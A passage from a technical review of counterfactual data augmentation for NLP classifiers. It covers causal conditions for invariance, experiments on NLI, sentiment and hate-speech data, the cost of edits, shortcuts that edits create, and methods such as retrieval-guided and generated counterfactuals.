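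Even a classifier with the right signature may not be invariant. Suppose half of all reviews have an even number of words, whatever their sentiment or country of origin. A classifier labels an American review positive if its word count is even, and a British review positive if its word count is odd. It labels half of the reviews from each country positive, both overall and among reviews with the same true label, so it has both signatures. But changing "color" to "colour" always reverses its prediction, because the edit changes the country and leaves the word count the same.

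Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for a classifier with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions sets a minimum on how often its predictions stay the same when Z changes. For example, if the classifier predicts "positive" half the time for each of two values of Z, changing Z might alter none of its predictions, all of them or any share in between.

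Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that training on accurate pairs avoids the gap between the signature and invariance, which is an argument for writing counterfactual texts.

But invariance can also be too strict. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z doesn't influence. If Z influences everything, the predictor has to give every text the same answer. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and real texts may be among the exceptions. Still, the result is a reason for caution with broad factors such as race. If a total-effect edit would change a patient's whole life history, an invariant classifier may have little left to use.

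### Why label-flipping edits should help

Label-flipping edits change Y and leave the spurious features alone, so they need a separate argument. In their 2020 analysis, Kaushik and colleagues replace the text with two numbers. In a film review, x₁ might measure praise, which is robust, and x₂ might measure how romantic the film sounds, which is spurious. A hidden cause z, perhaps the film's budget, affects both. If the text causes the label, then:

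x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u_y

Each u is independent random variation. A linear regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂ gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of zero, so it ignores the spurious feature.

The problem starts when the model measures x₁ imprecisely. Because x₂ shares a cause with x₁, it helps fill in what the measurement missed, so the regression gives it some weight. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data has a similar problem, because it represents the meaning of a text imperfectly.

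If the label causes the text, x₂ gets some weight even without measurement error. The reviewer's opinion y now produces the praise, and another property of the film, q, produces the romantic language:

y = bz + u_y

q = az + u_q

x₁ = dy + u₁

x₂ = cq + u₂

Praise is only an imperfect sign of the opinion, so x₂ adds information through z.

A label-flipping edit breaks this link, so z no longer connects x₂ to the label. When the text causes the label, the editor, rather than z, determines x₁. When the label causes the text, the editor chooses y and writes the text that follows from it. The table shows the weights when every coefficient and variance in the equations is 1, the measurement error on x₁ has a variance of 1, and the editor's choices have the same spread as the original values.

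| Data | Text causes label: x₁ | Text causes label: x₂ | Label causes text: x₁ | Label causes text: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exact measurement | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Original, imprecise x₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Edited, imprecise x₁ | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

These zeros depend on the editor leaving x₂ alone and setting x₁ or y independently of z.

Kaushik and colleagues derived a test from the model. If editors change the robust features, replacing the words in the passages they edited with random ones should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on outside data. Replacing the words the editors left alone should hurt performance on that data less, and might even improve it. The researchers made both kinds of replacement in the original film reviews, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on normal reviews. The SVM (support vector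 machine) in the table is a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Classifier and test data | Normal training reviews | Words that editors changed are random | All other words are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 28.4 percentage points (28.7 in the paper's text) when the edited words were replaced with random ones, and rose by 1.5 when the other words were replaced instead. BERT lost accuracy in both cases, though much less when the other words were replaced. Replacing only 10% of the other words raised BERT's Yelp score to 85.4%. Replacing all of them may have destroyed the context that BERT needs to interpret a sentence.

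On reviews that editors had changed to reverse the verdict, the SVM scored 51.8% after normal training but only 17.1% after training with random words in the edited passages. In the second case, it had to learn from the words the editors had left alone, which were still associated with the original verdict.

The test supports the idea that editors find the words that matter. When the researchers used a neural network's attention weights to choose the words instead, the difference disappeared. On Yelp, randomizing the chosen words cost the SVM 4.0 points, and randomizing the other words lowered its score by 5.5.

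The results are weaker evidence for the causal model as a whole. Someone with no causal theory would also expect a sentiment classifier to perform worse when most of the opinion words are missing. The NLI results also fit the prediction, but the researchers selected sentence pairs with many marked words, so the noise often replaced more marked words than unmarked ones.

Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge the "speculative nature of this analysis" and accept that real text doesn't divide neatly into robust and spurious variables. They present the linear model as a useful abstraction and a source of hypotheses rather than a full explanation of why label-flipping edits work.

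### The hidden facts an editor has to infer

The guarantees for label-preserving edits require the text that really would have resulted from a different value of Z. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, set out the three standard steps for computing it from a causal model:

1. **Abduction:** Use the original text x to infer the hidden causes U that produced it.
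2. **Action:** Set Z to its new value z′.
3. **Prediction:** Work out which text x′ the same hidden causes would produce with the new value.

For hidden causes that take separate values u, the steps combine into one formula:

P(X(z′) = x′ | X = x) = Σ P(x′ | do(Z = z′), U = u) · P(U = u | X = x)

The last factor is the abduction step. Often, several sets of hidden causes could have produced the same text, so the text has several possible counterfactuals, each with its own probability.

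The causes hidden from an editor are mostly facts about the writer, such as how interested the person who wrote the sentence about Congress was in American politics.

Automated rewriting has the same problem. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A program that rewrites another patient's note in this caregiver's style may add a false reading, because it treats a fact about the caregiver's patients as part of the caregiver's style.

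Their remedy is to give the program the patient's recorded vital signs, so that it has less to guess. In theory, this is enough if the extra records account for everything that affects both which caregiver a patient sees and what the note would say. That is a strong assumption even in a hospital, and most film reviews come with no comparable information about their authors.

### What happens when an editor overlooks sarcasm

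Guessed counterfactuals can cause problems even when most of them are right. Mouli and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends only on what the review tells readers about the product, so the classifier should ignore whether the reviewer likes it. They suppose that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each group likes the product.

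| Reviewer | Opinion of the product | Tone of the review | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes it | Positive | 45% |
| Straightforward | Dislikes it | Negative | 45% |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | Neutral | 5% |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | Positive | 5% |

Suppose that an editor receives a review with a positive tone and has to reverse the reviewer's opinion. The probability that the reviewer likes the product is

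P(likes | positive tone) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

The edited version of a positive-sounding review should have a negative tone if the reviewer likes what they reviewed, but a neutral tone if the reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes it. If about 90 out of 100 positive-sounding reviews are sincere and the rest are sarcastic, an exact set of edits would contain about 90 negative versions and 10 neutral ones.

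An editor who always assumes that a positive tone means a positive opinion would write 100 negative versions. The guess is right 90% of the time, but the neutral version never appears. The edits train the classifier to treat positive and negative tones alike, but they don't constrain how it treats a neutral tone.

But the gap closes if the seed examples include neutral reviews. In this model, only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes in a neutral tone, so the editor would correctly give the edited version a positive tone. That pair would train the missing invariance. A random sample of 1,000 reviews would contain about 50 neutral ones, so the problem arises mainly when the seed examples lack them, perhaps because the project discards reviews with an unclear tone or because the sample is small. A random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no neutral reviews.

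Mouli and colleagues prove that training on edits based on the likeliest value of Z does not, in general, guarantee counterfactual invariance. Their proof has two parts. They show that such edits never impose more constraints than exact ones, because every text that the guessing editor might write is also a possible exact counterfactual. They then give an example in which guessing imposes fewer constraints:

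X = Z + 2U

Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. U is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so X can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. If X = 1, there are two explanations:

- Z = 1 and U = 0, with a probability of 1/3. Changing Z to −1 would make X = −1.
- Z = −1 and U = 1, with a probability of 2/3. Changing Z to 1 would make X = 3.

Exact edits include both results, so the classifier has to treat 1, −1 and 3 alike. A guessing editor considers only the more likely explanation and connects 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but not 1 with −1. The classifier can therefore treat {1, 3} differently from {−1, −3}. Having seed examples with every possible value of X wouldn't fix this, though it would in the review example.

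Exact edits connect all four values, so a classifier invariant to them must give the same answer for all four. In this example, guessing makes the classifier less invariant but potentially more useful.

The theorem shows only that guessing can weaken invariance. Mouli and colleagues ran no experiment, so they don't show how often this happens with real texts or how much it lowers accuracy. If only 5% of future reviews are neutral, even a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose at most 5 percentage points of accuracy. But if 40% of reviewers on another website were sarcastic, 20% of the reviews would be neutral and the gap could matter a great deal.

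They propose that editors either consider every likely context or receive suggestions in proportion to how likely each context is. The second option requires an estimate of how common sarcasm is, which may differ between websites.

### Edits that follow different instructions

Instructions can also leave editors to guess the task, as in the "Congress" and "Parliament" example from the survey by Feder and colleagues. An invented dataset illustrates the consequences.

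Suppose we have 500 American texts about Congress, 80% of them negative, and 500 British texts about Parliament, 20% of them negative. Editors rewrite all 1,000 for the other country and copy the labels. Some make direct-effect edits, which change only the spelling and vocabulary, and others make total-effect edits, which also change the legislature. The project uses the data for two classifiers, one that predicts sentiment and one that identifies which country's legislature the text is about.

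| Share of total-effect edits | Negative share of texts in American spelling | Negative share of texts about Congress | Wrong country labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 68% | 400 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |

If 40% of the edits are total-effect edits, 400 texts name a different legislature but keep the old country label, so 20% of all 2,000 training texts are mislabeled for the country task. If only a quarter of the texts mentioned a legislature, about 100 labels would be wrong, because the two readings would produce the same edit for the rest.

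A classifier might still learn the right answer from the mixed data. Among texts with British spelling that mention Parliament, 500 originals have the correct label and 200 edits have the wrong one, so 71% of the labels are correct. But each total-effect edit trains the classifier to give the same answer when the legislature changes, even though the answer should change too. With only total-effect edits, half of the labels on these texts would be wrong, and the classifier would have no basis for choosing between the countries.

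For the sentiment classifier, all the labels remain correct, and the edits remove the correlation between spelling and sentiment whichever reading the editors choose. But in the mixed data, 68% of the texts about Congress are still negative, compared with 32% of those about Parliament.

The project could therefore claim that its mixed data train a sentiment classifier to ignore whether spelling is American or British, but not that they train it to ignore everything that follows from the author's country, because the legislature still predicts the label. For the country task, only the 600 direct-effect edits support a claim about spelling. If the editors didn't record which reading they followed, someone would have to find those 600 by comparing each edit with its seed example.

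## What models learn from incomplete and patterned edits

Edits that are each correct can still form a one-sided set. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with an NLI pair whose premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza.

| Version | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed example | The two children near the lady are eating something. | Entailment |
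| Edited verb | The two children near the lady are drinking something. | Contradiction |
| Edited number | The three children near the lady are eating something. | Contradiction |

Both edits are minimal and correctly labeled. But if editors only ever change verbs, "two" and every other word they leave alone appear once with each label, and a classifier that counts words gives them all a weight of zero. It learns to use the verb but not the number, whereas unedited data might have led it to use both.

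### How an unedited feature comes to look spurious

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has robust features x_r and spurious features x_s:

x_r = yμ_r + noise

x_s = yμ_s + noise

The vectors μ_r and μ_s describe how strongly the two groups of features correlate with the label. Both vectors have length 1, and the noise has variance 1. A linear regression on this data gives the features weights of μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. A robust model would use weights of μ_r/2 and zero.

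An ideal label-flipping edit shifts x_r by −2yμ_r, to where examples of the opposite class lie, and leaves x_s unchanged. The correlation between the spurious features and the label in the edited copies is then equal and opposite to that in the originals, so the weight on those features falls to zero and the regression reaches the robust solution.

Suppose editors change only some of the robust features, x_r1, and never touch the rest, x_r2. In the edited copies, x_r2 disagrees with the label just as x_s does, so its weight also falls to zero, even though x_r2 is robust and worth keeping.

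The damage depends on how much of the robust information the editors change. Let a be the squared length of μ_r1, the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features. If there are four equally informative robust features and editors change one, a = 0.25. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the robust model, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without any edits, it is 1/6, or about 0.167. With incomplete edits, it is

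error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The table compares this formula with the one in the paper's proof, which gives larger errors.

| Edited share, a | Error from the formula above | Error from the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 |
| 0.80 | 0.056 | 0.144 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Joshi and He state that incomplete edits do worse than no edits if a is below about 0.767, whereas the first formula gives a break-even point of 0.5. The difference arises because one step in their proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated, although in their model the two are correlated because both depend on the label. Leaving out that correlation gives an error of 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a, which leads to the 0.767 threshold. The correction matters to someone who edits three of the four features, since the published threshold implies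 that this is worse than no edits. Under both thresholds, a = 0.25 is worse than no augmentation and a = 0.8 is better.

The result also depends on the test data. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label at test time instead of being noise, the error without edits would rise to 7/18, or about 0.389. Incomplete edits would then help whenever a exceeded 0.125, because the model would still learn from them to ignore the spurious features.

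Each edit also doesn't have to change every robust feature. Suppose there are two equally informative robust features. If every edit changes the first, a = 0.5 and the edits achieve nothing. If half of the edits change the first and half change the second, the same regression has an error of only 0.045, even though each edit still changes only one feature.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

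To look for this effect in real text, Joshi and He used grammatical rules to sort Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six perturbation types. The counts below include the seed examples.

| Perturbation type | Example | NLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adding "not" to a sentence about a dog fetching something | 200 |
| Quantifier | "Many children" becomes "three children" | 344 |
| Lexical (same part of speech) | "Swimming" becomes "running" | 1,568 |
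| Insertion | "The man" becomes "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | "The lazy person" becomes "the person" | 562 |
| Phrase replacement | "Saw" becomes "had just met" | 2,760 |

The crowd workers wrote almost 14 times as many examples of phrase replacement as of negation. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, with a column for each set of test examples.

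| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions helped with other insertions but lowered accuracy by more than 7 percentage points on lexical edits and by 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements generalized best to other edit types, probably because this broad category includes changes that resemble them.

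Some of the harm depended on which examples the researchers sampled. In a second set of runs with different samples, the classifier trained on lexical edits beat the average classifier trained on unedited data on all six types. The classifier trained on insertions was still 4 points behind on lexical edits and 9 points behind on negation, though the negation test had only 80 examples, so 9 points is about seven examples. Insertions therefore seem to be narrow training data, but the evidence that training on lexical edits does harm is weak.

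The harm also largely disappeared when edits made up a small part of a larger dataset. With 7,000 training examples, 10% of them insertions, the classifier matched or slightly beat the unedited baseline on every type. Training on the ordinary examples was presumably enough to keep the classifier using the features that the editors had left alone.

Results were better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, where edits made up 683 of 9,427 training examples. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, with accuracy on quantifier edits rising from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on lexical edits and phrase replacements, but only by 2 to 3 points.

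### Edited examples or the same number of new ones

People who pay for training data need to know whether to buy edits or new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of NLI data:

- 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, consisting of seed examples and their edits
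- 8,300 unedited pairs from SNLI, the dataset that supplied the seeds
- the 1,700 seed examples alone

On MNLI, whose texts come from a wider range of sources, classifiers trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the seeds alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of unedited pairs. The edits therefore taught the classifiers nothing they wouldn't have learned from more ordinary data.

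One likely reason is that edited pairs repeat most of their wording. Even a good edit adds few new phrases if it changes only two words of a sentence. The unedited set contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the seeds.

Joshi and He found that with fewer than about 2,000 NLI examples, a mixture of seeds and edits gave higher accuracy on MNLI than unedited pairs. With more examples, the unedited pairs gave higher accuracy. A larger unedited sample keeps adding new robust features, whereas workers who have settled on a few kinds of edit mostly repeat them.

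The classifier's pretraining mattered too. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% with unedited data, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with unedited data. Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model can already learn robust features from the few ordinary examples that reveal them. Two models from 2018 and 2019 are too few to establish a trend.

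### What an edit costs

Comparing equal numbers of edits and new examples is fair only if an edit costs as much as a new example. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) asked how cheap an edit has to be to be worthwhile. They had crowd workers change up to four words in BoolQ questions, aiming to reverse the answer and leave a trained RoBERTa model with low confidence in it. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers removed questions without a clear majority answer. This process expanded about 4,000 seed questions into a collection of more than 17,000.

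Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost r. If each group contains one seed question and c − 1 edits, a budget of b pays for C groups:

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) · C

The table shows what a budget of 1,500 units buys with groups of four.

| Cost of an edit, r | Groups | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | about 536 | about 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

At r = 1, RoBERTa did about equally well when trained on edited groups and on 1,500 separate questions. At r = 0.6 or less, the edited groups were better value. For r = 0.6, Khashabi and colleagues' summary gives an advantage of 9% on questions edited by experts and 4.5% on questions from another dataset, but the caption to their results gives 3% to 5%. The two test sets had only 339 and 260 questions.

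The conclusion depends on r, which the researchers had to estimate. Their edits cost $0.20 each, and they compared this with $0.60 for a new question, a figure they describe as a typical price rather than one they had paid.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured writing time instead in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. They had 19 professional annotators write NLI hypotheses, three for each premise. Some started with empty boxes, and others edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. The researchers expected editing to be faster, but every method took 3 to 4 minutes per premise. If editing takes as long as writing from scratch, r is close to 1 and the advantage found for BoolQ disappears.

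However, the annotators weren't reversing the label of an existing pair, so this is only indirect evidence about label-flipping edits. The tasks also differ, since someone who has read a BoolQ passage can write several edits of the same question without rereading the passage, which may make edits cheaper there than in NLI. Cost estimates should also include the time needed to check the labels.

### Edits that create new shortcuts

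Workers hired by Kaushik and colleagues often inserted "no" to write a contradiction. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions more often in the edited data than in the seed examples.

This happened even though the workers also edited premises, which has the opposite effect. Suppose 30 seed hypotheses contain a negation and 18 of them, or 60%, are contradictions. Premise edits supply the other two labels for each hypothesis, making 90 pairs and lowering the share of contradictions to 33%. But if workers add a negation to 120 of the hypotheses they rewrite as contradictions, and to no others, 150 of the resulting 210 pairs, or 71%, are contradictions.

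The classifiers learned the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data. On a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Huang and colleagues ran the same test and found that the edited data gave worse results than the 1,700 seeds alone.

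Editing can weaken the negation shortcut. Of the 255 hypotheses with "never" that Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote from scratch, 231 were contradictions. When the annotators edited a copy of the premise instead, the link between negation and contradiction almost vanished. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 57.9% on the data written from scratch and 40.4% on the edited data. Starting all three hypotheses from the same sentence may have kept their wording similar.

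But the cleaner data were less useful as preparation for other tasks. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. Its average score was 72.2 with the hypotheses written from scratch, 69.6 with the edited premises and 67.3 with no NLI training. Removing a shortcut evidently isn't enough to make data more useful for other tasks if the data also lose variety.

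Joshi and He report a second shortcut, word overlap. Among pairs whose hypothesis takes more than 90% of its words from the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the seeds. They also tested classifiers on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. Classifiers trained on either kind of data scored below 10%, so we can't tell from this test whether the edits made them rely more on word overlap.

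In content moderation, the shortcut can be a word for a group of people. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained sexism and hate speech classifiers with and without edited posts. They tested the classifiers on posts from other sources, both harmful and harmless, that mention gender or another identity. Each cell in the table gives BERT's result with original data only, followed by its result with a mixture of original and edited data.

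| Test posts | F1 score | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |

The sexism test had 1,178 sexist posts and 1,046 harmless ones. When trained with edited data, BERT caught about 365 more sexist posts but wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. Its F1 score rose, even though a platform that removed flagged posts would silence many more people for mentioning women, including some who were reporting sexism.

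In further tests, models trained on edits that changed gender or identity words often flagged the largest share of harmless posts. Replacing "women" in the earlier example, "Women are terrible drivers", leaves the word associated with sexism. Mixing in other types of edits, such as added negations, reduced the problem.

Edited data did help on HateCheck, a purpose-built collection of hateful and harmless posts. BERT flagged 24% of the harmless posts without edited data and 8% with it. The posts it newly got right included warm remarks about minorities. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed words for emotions, which would have taught the classifier to tell affection from hatred, a distinction the test happened to require.

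### Why the sentiment results were better

Kaushik and colleagues' film review edits raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from other sources by about 4 to 5 points, compared with the same number of unedited reviews. Several things could explain why NLI edits did worse.

The amount of data can't be the main reason edits helped more in sentiment analysis than in NLI. The sentiment gains came from about 3,400 reviews, well above the roughly 2,000 examples at which NLI edits lost their advantage. Reviews are longer than NLI pairs, however, so 3,400 of them contain far more text.

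The task probably matters. An editor has to change a film review in several places to keep it coherent, so one edit can cover many robust features, which corresponds to *a* being near 1 in the linear model. An NLI edit may change one word and leave every other relevant feature alone. Text length doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because edits of short sexist posts also raised the F1 score on outside data.

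**The variety of edits** has the most direct support. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 NLI examples and increased the number of perturbation types, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. The experiment does not show whether variety explains the difference between NLI and sentiment, since nobody has sorted the film review edits by type.

Edits may also help less when a model has stronger pretraining. In sentiment analysis, the Bi-LSTM gained more from edits than BERT did, and in NLI, RoBERTa lost accuracy where BERT did not. But the positive sentiment results come from BERT and older models, while most of the negative NLI results come from RoBERTa, so the difference could be due to the task or the classifier. Khashabi and colleagues also used RoBERTa and still found a benefit when edits were cheap.

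These explanations can all be partly true, and the noising test described earlier doesn't contradict any of them. Classifiers did worse in that test when random words replaced the passages that people had edited, which shows that editors change words that matter. Joshi and He argue that other words matter as well.

### Tests since 2025

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that trained a current large language model on one type of label-flipping edit and tested it on another. The negative NLI results are therefore untested on current models. Recent work covers two related questions.

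It is unclear whether better automated rewriters solve the problem of incomplete and patterned edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit NLI pairs and topic-labeled sentences in six languages, then added the edits to the training data of a multilingual version of BERT. Depending on the rewriter, accuracy on English NLI rose from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, but accuracy on Swahili NLI fell from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%. Accuracy on Swahili topic classification fell by 2 to 8 points.

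Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to wrong labels. Edits of the topic sentences usually changed a classifier's prediction but often left the true topic unchanged. This failure would limit the benefit even if the edits were varied. The classifier was also small and old, so the study is better evidence about recent rewriters than about recent classifiers.

Reward models score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They have shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied shortcuts based on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs of answers where neither showed the feature and people had preferred one to the other. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference.

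After training on these pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from the majority human judgment in 32.5% of comparisons on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the training overcorrected, because the original models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's and their preference for flattery was weaker.

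Here a patterned edit affects a more recent model. In the added pairs, the list is always in the rejected answer, so a reward model can learn to give lists lower scores even where readers find them useful. The increases are small, and the human judgements cover only 100 pairs per feature, so some of the change may be due to chance. The direction is still what one would expect from edits that always attach a feature to the same label.

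Other work on reward models plans for the risk of off-target changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that an edit to a relevant quality of an answer may also change irrelevant ones, and counters this by adding pairs labeled as ties. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of free rewriting by a language model.

### Which failures clearer instructions could prevent

Several of these failures come from gaps in the instructions. Nobody told the NLI workers to avoid using "no" to write contradictions, and workers who had to make sexist posts harmless with as few changes as possible could simply delete the word "women". A rule against each habit would remove that shortcut without changing the task, but only if the people writing the instructions have noticed the habit.

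Other failures would remain even if every editor followed perfect instructions. Changing "eating" to "drinking" is what a minimal label-flipping edit should do, but it still leaves "two" in texts with both labels. No instruction about a single text can correct this, because the problem is which edits the whole collection contains. The reward model data has the same problem, since an edit can add a list, change nothing else and still contribute to a new bias.

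When editors change fewer words, they add fewer new phrases to the training data, so for a given number of examples, smaller edits always produce less varied language. Stricter instructions may also make each edit slower to write and check. For question answering, that would matter if it raised the cost of an edit above 0.6 times that of a new question, the highest ratio at which Khashabi and colleagues found a clear advantage for edits.

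## Ways to specify and check counterfactual edits more tightly

Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the faults described so far, but fixing one often leaves another in place or makes it worse. For instance, methods that make edits more varied have also produced many wrong labels.

### Showing the editor real sentences

Editors who need to contradict a sentence often insert "not" or swap a word for its antonym. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, tried to break this habit by giving the editor words from real texts. Their method has two steps:

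1. A search program looks through 7 to 8 million sentences for ones that are related to the seed example but would have a different label. The researchers trained it to rank counterfactuals written by people above paraphrases of the seed.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, receives the seed example, a list of words from the retrieved sentences, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers, and four worked examples. It then edits the seed.

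In one NLI pair, a speaker gives their taxes as "a hundred and thirty five", and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". Without retrieved words, GPT-3 contradicted this with "My taxes are not $135". The search program found a sentence about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use. With words from that sentence, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".

The table counts the kinds of edit that GPT-3 made to examples from MNLI.

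| Kind of edit | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with retrieved words |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,400 | 691 |
| Lexical, which includes antonyms | 2,184 | 1,073 |
| Quantifier | 290 | 138 |
| Insertion | 705 | 1,303 |
| Unclassified | 3,545 | 4,577 |

Retrieval roughly halved the number of negations and lexical edits. Almost half of the edits made with retrieved words fit none of the categories, so the counts show that familiar edits became less common but don't measure how varied the new ones are.

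Dixit and colleagues then trained DeBERTa, a classifier from 2020, on the original data plus the edits. The first three columns give results on sentiment tests, and the last gives results on HANS, the NLI test for reliance on word overlap.

| Edits added | Twitter posts | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3 alone | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 64.4% |
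| GPT-3 with retrieved words | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 72.6% |
| Crowd workers' edits of the same film reviews | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | Not tested |

GPT-3's usual edits hurt performance on HANS, while edits that used retrieved words improved it. The retrieved words had to be relevant to help. Replacing the trained search program with ordinary keyword matching lowered accuracy to 60.5%.

The remaining problem is wrong labels. In samples of 100 edits per task, 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the NLI pairs were mislabeled. This probably did little harm to the classifiers because the edits added only 7% to the film review data and 3% to the NLI data, so fewer than 3% of all training labels were wrong. A project that relied more heavily on such edits would have to check their labels. Current language models may make fewer errors than GPT-3 did.

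Retrieved sentences can also help human editors. People edited 200 MNLI examples with and without them, and the edits made with retrieved sentences shared fewer phrases with the originals (0.09 versus 0.31, where 1 means identical). This shows that people changed more of each sentence. Dixit and colleagues interpret it as greater diversity, but the measure compares each edit only with its own original, so people could all have made the same kind of change.

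### Giving up minimal edits

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, went further and let a program write a new sentence. The program first picks out the words that name concepts, mostly nouns, by looking them up in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive film reviews, or only on negative ones, then writes a sentence with the opposite sentiment to the original. It starts from the original's first word or its longest neutral opening, and searches for the text with the highest value of

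p(text) − λ · (number of required concepts missing)

The large penalty λ makes it favour sentences that contain all the concept words.

This keeps the words constant but not necessarily what they refer to. In one negative review, the writer is amazed that the makers of a watered-down film "had the guts to call it Wuthering Heights at all". The positive version says that the film "guts its source material" and praises "the talents of jean renoir", a director the original never mentions. "Guts" has become a verb, and "Heights" is no longer part of a title. The new review shares some vocabulary with the old one, but it can't be defended as what the same author would have written about the same film.

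The edits still helped a little. The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy over 30 runs, with 2,203 edits from each source.

| Edits added | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Automatic antonym swaps | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser edits, starting from the neutral opening | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Crowd workers' edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

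Similarity to the original mattered even here. When the program was not required to use particular words, its reviews helped less on every test except the ordinary IMDb one. Howard and colleagues also generated several edits of each sentence and compared the closest with the most distant. The closest edits gave slightly higher accuracy on Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%), and made almost no difference on Yelp. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies between minimal edits and unrelated new examples.

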